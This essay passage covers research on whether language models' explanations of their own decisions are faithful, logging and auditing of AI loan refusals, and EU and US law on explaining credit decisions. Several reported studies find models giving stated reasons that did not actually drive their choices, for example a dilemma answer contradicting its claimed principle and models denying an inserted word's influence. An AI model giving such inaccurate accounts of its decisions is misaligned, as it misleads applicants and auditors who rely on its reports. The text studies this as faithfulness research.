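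The strongest result, in the bottom right corner, is unrelated to the stated reason. The same irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had rejected by name. This may be because a model tends to name its runner-up, which needs only a slight advantage to win. An auditor who added the missing fact and saw the decision change could easily overestimate the influence of the stated reason unless they also tried an irrelevant sentence.

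The missing facts also fitted the profiles more naturally than the irrelevant sentences did. In the first run, the effect on the rejected candidate was weaker and no longer significant among the pairs of sentences that were most alike in how naturally they fitted. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. The six models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and most belonged to one family, so larger models might behave differently.

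In about 32 per cent of their specific complaints, the models said a fact was missing when it was in the profile they had been given. Those explanations could still be faithful, because a model that overlooked a date could have rejected a film for lacking one. But this error would be serious in an explanation that a bank sent to an applicant, and software could catch it by checking the complaint against the file.

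An early version of Rastogi's software misread 17.1 per cent of the answers it was tested on, mistaking the candidate the model had just rejected for the one it chose. If the error had remained, six of the twelve comparisons would have survived the correction instead of four.

### What explanations add to a prediction

A model's explanations of its own answers help other models, and perhaps people, predict what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. For example, a model might read a patient's details, say whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then saw another patient who differed in at most two respects and predicted the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Both patients came from real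 records, which avoided the strange cases that random edits produce.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

- simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀
- normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The second measure, the normalised gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produce. If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the plain gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gain from 11 to 36.5 per cent.

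Even so, for between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors that read the explanation got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, so the principle it gave can't have decided its choice. Normalised gain averaged only 6 per cent on dilemmas like this, compared with 42.8 per cent on questions about diabetes.

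A model that answers inconsistently is also hard to predict, even if its explanations are good. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest normalised gain possible given this randomness. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91 per cent and the actual gain was 34.9 per cent, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains no self-knowledge, because any sensible remark about chest pain and cholesterol would help. Mayne and colleagues checked this with a version of the test that Nisbett and Wilson wanted for people. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7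 per cent with the replacements.

The difference is small, but it held even when the outsider was a stronger model. It also held for the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought that they could consult. The outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so these explanations seem to be useful mostly because capable models share knowledge about what usually matters in such cases.

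### Asking a model to change its own mind

A model can also explain a decision by showing what would have changed it. In the loan case, a separate program searched for a counterfactual application. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to write their own counterfactuals. For example, a model judged whether a film review was positive, edited the review as little as possible, aiming to reverse its own verdict, and then judged the edited version. The researchers counted how often the verdict changed.

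Among the ten models tested, which had between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the larger ones did much better. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the verdict.

Larger models may do better here because they are better at writing and recognising negative reviews, rather than because they have more self-knowledge. A model that changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" will probably flip its own verdict, but the same edit would flip most other models' verdicts too. To separate these abilities from self-knowledge, a researcher could check whether a model's own edits flip its verdicts more often than another model's edits do, preferably on cases where the two models disagree.

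Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make explanations look better while making them less faithful. When they told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but flipped the verdict less often. A bank that chose explanations by how sensible they looked would have picked the less faithful ones.

### Training models to report accurately

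Developers might improve self-explanations by training models to give accurate ones. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* gives its name to this approach, in which people would ask a model about itself instead of building special tools to examine it. The training is difficult because nobody has a list of correct explanations to train on, since the correct explanation depends on what caused that particular model's answer.

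Cheah and colleagues avoided this problem by using the model's own behaviour to determine what its explanation should mention. They inserted either a stray word or an opinion, such as a teacher's view that the answer was A, into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. During training, an explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

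The researchers trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and measured on new questions how strongly an insertion's effect on the answer correlated with its mention in the explanation. The correlation started near zero and rose after training to 0.54 and 0.40 for stray words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 for opinions. Half the insertions in their data had changed the answer. With that balance, if a model's errors are evenly split between omissions and fabrications, a correlation of 0.6 means that its explanations handle the insertion correctly in 8 cases out of 10.

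In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but when they had to explain a decision in their own words, they often said that the word hadn't affected it. Training a model to detect an influence therefore didn't make it disclose one. (The paper gives identical figures for detecting opinions and for disclosing them, to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.)

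There are reasons to be cautious about the gains. Cheah and colleagues used the original models to determine which insertions mattered, and didn't update this as training changed the models. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting towards the explanations that training rewarded. The skill also hardly transferred. Llama trained on stray words got a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, but training on opinions didn't help it with stray words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. If the models had learned a general ability to identify what influenced them, it should have transferred better.

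In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied to language models a method that Morris, a co-author, had used with people choosing homes and films. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two things of one kind, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much the character liked or disliked features such as high ceilings. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from 50 new choices per character, and asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights.

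| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, after training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters with no trained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters with no trained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

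The design rules out common sense as an explanation, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The top row confirms that untrained models couldn't guess the weights. The models also couldn't work them out by looking back at their choices, which were in other conversations. For the third row, the researchers tested each model on characters whose correct reports it hadn't seen.

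The bottom two rows are less conclusive. In one case, the models chose a cereal as Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, using whatever preferences they thought he would have. Anyone could guess that a poor man would care about the price. Training on reports might have taught the models to express such guesses better, for example by using the whole scale and giving negative weights to features a character disliked.

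### Access or better guesses

A bank would like to know whether a trained model's explanations draw on the process behind its decisions or are only better guesses. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, a model might often explain its answers correctly by guessing. If the question seems to point to B, the teacher says A and the answer is A, any reader could infer that the teacher's opinion changed the answer.

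One way to test whether a model has special access to the reasons for its decisions is to train a second model on the same examples and see whether it explains those decisions equally well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than other methods can. Plunkett and colleagues cite an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. But a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reporting on it, which requires no knowledge of why it would answer that way.

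Even if a model described its decisions more accurately than an outsider could, that wouldn't show that its report was based on the particular decision. Training that makes GPT-4o choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also make it more likely to report that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The choice and the report would then both come from training, and neither would depend on the other. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results. Such a report is still useful, as is knowing that a loan officer is generally strict about debt. But it would be wrong about any refusal decided by something unusual, such as an odd word in the application.

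Researchers can also change the wording around a model while keeping its situation the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, a task that was secretly impossible. At each step, the models rated how unpleasant their current state was from 1 to 7. They also had a tool that was described as resetting their internal state to a baseline but did nothing. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although no attempt at the task succeeded. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect. Further tests showed that the tool's description mattered more than the message it returned.

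Szeider grants that the models may have been accurately reporting an internal state that the description had changed. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of progress on the task, but they don't show whether the models have access to their own states. To find out, researchers have to change the internal state directly, keep the text the same, and check whether the report changes to match.

### A standard for internal evidence

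Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for such experiments. In the test case, a sentence before each multiple-choice question said that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was X, where X was always wrong. This raised the share of answers naming X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models. When asked to explain those answers, the models credited the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of explanations, depending on the model. These rates can't show whether the explanations drew on the expert's opinion without naming it, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals.

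Researchers usually offer one of three kinds of evidence that one part of a model's computation uses information from another. They show that a few components carry most of an effect, that copying internal states from one run into another changes the result, or that they can read the information from the model's internal states. Eftekharizadeh argues that each of these can happen even if the computation doesn't use the information. The proposed standard therefore requires researchers to repeat the same procedure with the information removed, as a control, and to count as evidence only the amount by which the original result exceeds the control.

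Eftekharizadeh's copying test did not establish that the explanation draws on the decision. Copying internal states from the decision into the run that produced the explanation moved the measure of the explanation by 0.194, but states from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option moved it almost as much, by 0.189. Apparently any copied state would have disturbed the explanation, whatever the expert had said. The evidence from components also fell short, because the most important ones beat a matched random set by a factor of 1.85, and the rules required at least 2.

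The main test used a pattern in the model's internal numbers that revealed which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh erased the pattern, or replaced it with the one for a different option, and measured how far the next word of the explanation shifted. On this scale, 1 is the shift caused by actually changing the expert's opinion in the text. The control was a pattern fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels that said which option the expert had named. If θ is the effect of the real pattern and θ₀ the effect of the control, the share of the effect that the control reproduces is

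R = |θ₀| / |θ|

To pass, a model has to meet three conditions that Eftekharizadeh fixed in advance:

- θ is clearly different from zero.
- R is below 0.5, even at the top of its margin of error.
- θ₀ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, including its margin of error.

Each model also had to pass a second control, a random pattern with a similar statistical shape, but this control was too easy to pass. In Llama 3.2 3B, the real pattern predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly, and erasing it had a clearly larger effect than erasing the random one. The model still failed because the pattern with scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The effect of erasing the real pattern was also tiny, at about 0.3 per cent of the shift from changing the expert's opinion.

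The other two models in the main study also failed. A fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, passed the test that replaced the pattern but not the one that erased it. Even that pass is doubtful because the replacements changed the model's internal numbers about three times as much as one control did and about twelve times as much as the other. Eftekharizadeh also acknowledges a weakness in the design. The answer stayed fixed at X, so changing the expert's opinion also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. An explanation might respond to the disagreement rather than to which option the expert chose.

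A failure means only that the experiment hasn't established a link between the explanation and the cause of the decision. The explanation might depend on the expert's opinion through a part of the network that Eftekharizadeh didn't edit, or in a form that a single pattern can't capture. Such a link was also unlikely to be found in these models, since their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert.

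The standard would probably be more informative when applied to models that already report accurately, such as those that learned Macbeth's preferences in flats. A researcher could look for the internal pattern that makes the model choose low ceilings, reverse it, and ask the model again how much weight it gives each feature. If the choices and the reported weight both changed, by much more than under a scrambled control, the report would depend on what drives the choices. If the model began choosing high ceilings but still reported that Macbeth preferred low ones, its earlier accurate reports must have had another source.

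## Decision records and the legal duty to explain

A bank that can't trust a language model's account of its own refusals can still record what the model received and what it did. If the record is good enough, an auditor can replay the decision by running the same steps again. A language model that looks up documents and uses other software needs a longer record than the points model did:

- the application exactly as the model received it, mistakes included
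- the version of every model involved
- the instructions the bank gave the language model
- its settings, including the random seed (the number that starts its sequence of random choices)
- a copy of each document it retrieved
- each request it sent to another program, and the reply
- the pass mark and any other rules the bank applied to the output
- what people did, including who looked at the case and whether they overruled the model
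- the time of each step

The bank has to keep copies of the documents the model read because the originals change. If the record only links to the lending policy, an auditor who follows the link in June will find the June policy, even if the model read a different one in March.

### The loan refusal as a log

Suppose the bank with the points model now has a language model handle its applications. The language model reads the form, fetches the credit file, sends the figures to the points model and writes the letter. A loan officer can overrule the result. The log for the refused applicant might look like this:

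| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Form arrives, with an income of £2,400 a month and a postcode |
| 09:14:03 | Language model version 3.1 starts, with instructions version 12 and seed 7301 |
| 09:14:05 | It retrieves the lending policy of 3 February (copy attached) |
| 09:14:06 | It requests the credit file, which lists repayments of £1,080 a month |
| 09:14:08 | It sends a debt ratio of 45% and the postcode to points model version 4.2, which returns 635 − 15 − 40 = 580 |
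| 09:14:08 | 580 is below the pass mark of 600, so the result is a refusal |
| 09:31:40 | Loan officer opens the file |
| 09:31:52 | Loan officer confirms the refusal |
| 09:32:10 | Language model writes a letter giving the debt ratio as the reason |

An auditor can check that £1,080 is 45 per cent of £2,400, rerun version 4.2 to get 580, and look up the pass mark in the attached policy. If the applicant proves that £180 of those repayments were for a credit card she had already cleared, the auditor can correct the ratio to 37.5 per cent and work out that the mistake didn't change the result, because she would have scored only 595 even with no deduction for debt. The log also shows that the officer spent twelve seconds on the case, and that the letter came after the decision and left out the larger deduction.

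Much of this depends on the entry from the points model, which happens to list the causes and their sizes. Suppose the language model had made the decision alone. The log would show that it read the postcode, read the repayments three lines later, and refused. The auditor would know the order of events but not whether the postcode, the repayments, or both affected the decision. To find out, she would have to rerun the case with a different postcode. The log would make this a fair test because it records what she needs to keep the same.

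A successful replay also does not show that the refusal was right. The bank can replay a decision made under a bad lending policy just as well as one made under a good policy, and since it never made the loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Making changes detectable

An append-only log lets the bank add entries but not change or delete old ones. If the log is stored on the bank's own computers, its staff might get round that restriction, so outsiders need a way to detect tampering. The usual method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function it should be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

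The bank calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone later changes the postcode deduction from 40 to 0, the fingerprint of that entry changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The bank could still recalculate the chain from that point. To make this detectable, it has to regularly give the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator. If it does this every midnight, it can still rewrite today's entries without detection, but not yesterday's.

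Arranging the fingerprints in a tree lets an applicant check that the log contains her entry without seeing anyone else's. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 fingerprints, because doubling 1 twenty times gives roughly a million.

A bank can also commit itself to a model before using it by publishing the fingerprint C = H(r, m), where m is the model file and r is a secret random number. If an auditor asks for the model in June, the bank hands over r and m, and she checks that they produce the fingerprint published in March. The bank therefore can't swap in a more respectable model after a complaint. The random number matters most when the bank commits to something easy to guess, such as an applicant's debt ratio as a whole-number percentage. Without r, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

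These methods show that an entry hasn't changed, but not that it was true to begin with. A bank could record a false deduction at the time of the decision, or leave some decisions out of the log. Replay helps detect false entries. If the bank recorded no deduction for the postcode, replay would produce a score of 620, which doesn't fit a refusal. To help detect missing entries, the bank could print each entry's fingerprint in the customer's letter. An applicant who couldn't find that fingerprint in the log would have good evidence that something was wrong.

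### Why a language model may not replay exactly

The points model gives 580 every time, but a language model may give different answers from the same record, even with the same seed. The seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to pick each word, but the probabilities can still shift slightly because computers round their results at each step.

Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps only three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 both times and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more figures but perform billions of additions, which they split among many processors. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other customers' requests the machine is handling. The differences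 are tiny, but they can change which word the model writes if "approve" and "refuse" are almost tied, and everything the model writes next builds on that word.

Engineers can make the additions run in a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. A bank that rents its model from another company may not be able to fix the order, and the supplier may also update or retire the model before anyone complains about a decision.

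The bank should therefore record the model's full output, ideally with the probability of each word, rather than rely on regenerating it later. An auditor who still has the model can feed the recorded text back in and check that the model was likely to choose each word at that point. She can also run the case a hundred times. If the model refuses 98 times, the original refusal was typical, but if it refuses 55 times, the application was nearly as likely to be approved. The applicant would then have grounds for a complaint that an auditor could not have found from the log of a single run.

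### What the law asks for

A court deciding only whether a refusal was lawful may still need to know what produced it. Legal scholar Karen Yeung and computer scientist Adrian Weller point out in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (2018) that a decision is legally justified only if no forbidden factor influenced it.

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring nearly everything an applicant could want. They think that a person who contests an automated decision should receive the justification, the chain of causes, the input data and details of the system it ran on. The laws themselves ask for less, and some don't apply yet:

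| Duty | What it mainly asks for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Cause | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human review, which in practice produces a justification | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Record | For credit systems, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Cause or justification, depending on the reading | In force on paper, effect uncertain |
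| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Cause | In force, but without the guidance on AI |
| Colorado's AI law | Part of the record | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant have a person at the bank intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

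The bank might argue that Article 22 doesn't cover the refusal because its loan officer spent twelve seconds on it, but Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that token human involvement isn't enough. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted the article broadly. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, described in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer a contract.

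A bank could grant a review that met the wording of Article 22 but did the applicant little good. A second officer might open the file, see the debt ratio and uphold the refusal because of it. The applicant would have had a human review and a chance to put her case, but she would still not know about the postcode.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

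### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman the judgment calls CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had done this, the company sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information indicated that her credit was very good.

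An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't explained itself. The company sent CK nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she went back to court. The new court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list was close to an audit trail: her data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation by checking whether the formula produced those scores.

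The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The bank that showed Lucie all 150,000 connections in its neural network would fail this test. The company had to make clear which of CK's data it had used, however complicated the system was, and explain why its real assessment differed from the one it had sent her. The Court added that the Austrian judges might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

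This calls for a causal explanation, so Dun & Bradstreet must describe the method it "actually applied" rather than a sensible one it could have used but didn't. The judgment is weaker on how CK could tell which of these she had been given. The Austrian court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check that the explanation was accurate, and the Court of Justice did not fully answer.

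A company could therefore meet most of the wording without revealing much. It might list a dozen kinds of data, with the postcode ninth. Or it might tell the applicant that another £5,000 of income would have got her the loan, which could be true even if her postcode counted most against her. Counterfactual searches and methods like SHAP produce many accurate statements, and the judgment doesn't specify which one a bank must give.

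These rights could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which also covered other parts of the GDPR. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the states had agreed on their position and would negotiate with the European Parliament next. Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand until those talks produce a law.

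### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal one. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or the court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see.

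Companies have a much stronger case for keeping the full scoring formula secret than for withholding an applicant's own line of the log. A rival that collected enough applicants' letters could rebuild the whole table of points, but one applicant's deductions reveal very little of it and are exactly what she needs to know. Disclosing them does carry some risk, since an applicant who learned that her postcode had lowered her score by 40 points might apply again from a cousin's address.

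The Court's compromise lets an independent body compare the explanation with the method the company actually used, which the applicant can't do herself. How well this protects her depends on whether the regulator has the staff and skill to rerun the decision or only reads what the company sends.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. If the bank has committed to its model in advance, it can in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that the model gives this applicant 580, without revealing anything else about the model. Such a proof takes far more computing than the decision itself. It would confirm only the score, so she would still need to ask what had lowered it.

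### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems are working. For credit systems, however, the article doesn't list what the record must contain. A bank might log only start times, stop times and error messages, claim to have complied, and still be unable to reconstruct how the system reached any of its refusals.

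The duty isn't in force yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. According to the National Law Review, the date for credit assessment, among other uses, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. If a decision significantly harms someone, they can ask the bank what role the AI system played and what the "main elements of the decision" were. The article covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, so the bank would still have to give an explanation if a loan officer made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

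It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until then. An applicant could reply that the legislators listed what they wanted to postpone and left this article out. The bank probably has the better argument, because the amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly.

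The phrase "main elements" is also ambiguous. It could mean the factors that produced the decision or the considerations that support it. Suppose the bank writes that an AI system calculated a score, an officer confirmed the result, and the main elements were the applicant's income and debts. That explanation may well be enough under the second reading.

### Refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to disclose the causes of their decisions for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons why a lender refused them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates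 to her creditworthiness. The bank's letter, which named the 15-point deduction and left out the 40-point one, would probably be unlawful.

The commentary allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons, and they can give different results. One is to pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the average applicant loses 10 points for postcode and 5 for debt, this applicant is 30 points worse on postcode and 10 worse on debt, the same figures SHAP gave, so her postcode comes first. Another is to compare her with people who only just passed. If they lost an average of 32 points for postcode and 3 for debt, she is 8 points worse on postcode and 12 worse on debt. This puts her debt ratio first, so a careful bank would give both postcode and debt ratio as reasons.

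Even a lawful notice can be of little use to the applicant. Under the commentary, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can also avoid most arguments about trade secrets. A notice that read "debt ratio; location of home" would comply. She wouldn't learn from it that her location lost her more than twice as many points as her debts did, or that clearing her debts wouldn't have got her the loan.

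The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once explained how these rules apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that use complex algorithms that they still had to give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for lenders to tick, including excessive debts but not a postcode. The bureau said that lenders couldn't rely on the list if it didn't accurately give their reasons.

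The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the bureau had issued it without consulting the public. The claim of conflict seems wrong on the main point, because Regulation B's appendix already says that ticking the closest reason on the form isn't enough. The claim is stronger where the circular asked for extra detail. For example, the circular suggested that a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of her spending may have to describe the spending, but the commentary says that lenders needn't explain how a factor counted against an applicant.

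The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal doesn't change the Act, the regulation or the commentary, so a lender that uses AI still has to give its actual reasons. But lenders now have less official advice on how to do so, and perhaps less reason to expect the bureau to check.

An accurate notice is also less useful if the applicant can't act on the reason it gives. The bureau has eliminated or narrowed three of Regulation B's protections for equal access to credit, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group have sued to restore them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts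 Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A notice that gives "rental history" as the reason may accurately report what the model used without telling the applicant what her rental history was standing in for.

Colorado's amended AI law gives people part of the record of a decision. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An applicant could use this right to discover that the bank had counted a credit card she'd already paid off. But if she was refused because of her postcode, the list could include the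 postcode without showing that it was the reason.

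## When a good justification is enough

Most of the laws on credit decisions concern the cause of a refusal, but mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing how it was found. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

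If Claude wrote a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could accept it without knowing how Claude found it. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a program can check whether each line follows from earlier ones. The file would contain everything that bears on the result, so the proof would hold even if Claude had found it by luck. People would still have to read the statement of the theorem, to make sure that it is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, and look for any extra assumptions. A mathematician who wants to prove something else might also badly want to know how Claude found the argument.

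Decisions about people rarely meet these conditions. Lenders disagree about how much debt is too much, and a refusal letter can leave out something important even if every step in its reasoning is correct.

### The case for asking only for reasons

Babic and colleagues think that a justification can be enough for decisions about people too. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. People can trust something without understanding how it works.
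2. The causes of a complex model's decisions are usually out of reach.
3. We judge people's decisions by the reasons they give, not by what moved them.
4. Only normative reasons can show that a decision was right.

They conclude that what matters to people subject to automated decisions is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation.

For the first premise, they point out that doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain. Patients trust a medicine because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve it. Peters (2024) argues similarly in *Living with Uncertainty* that researchers in science may be unsure what produced an opaque system's output, but anyone who generalises from data risks being wrong, even without a computer.

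Trials work because researchers can count how many patients got better, whereas a bank can't tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Even a good record doesn't justify every decision. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a nurse asking why a heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient. Nobody would accept the answer that leaving it there must have been right because the surgeon is the best in the world.

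Babic and colleagues add that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, open and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs that cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Patients who understood the algorithm would trust it less. But they would be right to trust it less, and they would need to know how it worked to discover the rule about the car. A justification that mentioned only medical need and the odds of a successful transplant would lead them to trust an algorithm that didn't deserve their trust.

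The second premise rests on the failures of post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared these methods to a court clerk who says that a judge denied a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk's reason fits the case but does little to explain the decision.

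This premise seems too pessimistic. Babic and colleagues want an explanation to give motivating reasons, which a model doesn't have. But the loan applicant only wants to know whether her postcode changed the decision, and the bank can test that.

The third premise draws on appeal courts, which review a trial judge's stated reasons and seldom ask what led her to the decision. Babic and colleagues also use the example of a child who throws a rock through a window. A parent who demands an explanation wants to know why he thought it was acceptable, not how he bent down and moved his arm. That is true, but if he says that he smelled gas and wanted to let it out, she will surely want to know whether that was really why he did it, even if there was a leak.

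The fourth premise is hard to dispute, since no one can tell from a list of causes whether a decision was right. But some of the normative reasons for or against a decision are facts about what caused it.

### Two patients

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and wants to know why an algorithm has put him low in the queue. They would justify his place by comparing him with the other patients on need, the likely success of a transplant, and how many years of good health it would bring. They would also allow for absolute limits. Society might insist, for instance, that race should never enter into the decision.

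Comparing Tom's health with other people's can't show what caused the decision, including whether the algorithm used his race. A full justification of his place therefore needs some evidence about how the algorithm produced it.

The same problem arises in the most extreme version of the case that Babic and colleagues describe. Fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, fill the first 50 places. Fifty healthier Black patients in their twenties fill the rest, and Tom is 57th. The order looks indefensible, but Babic and colleagues suggest that someone might defend it if coin flips had decided everybody's place. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Anyone who offered this defence would have to produce a record of the draw, and the defence would fail if no draw had happened.

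Some philosophers go further and argue that a good justification does everything people want from transparency. They propose pairing an opaque model with a second model that writes an argument for each recommendation, whether or not the argument matches how the first model reached it. (Babic and colleagues would leave the moral reasoning to people.)

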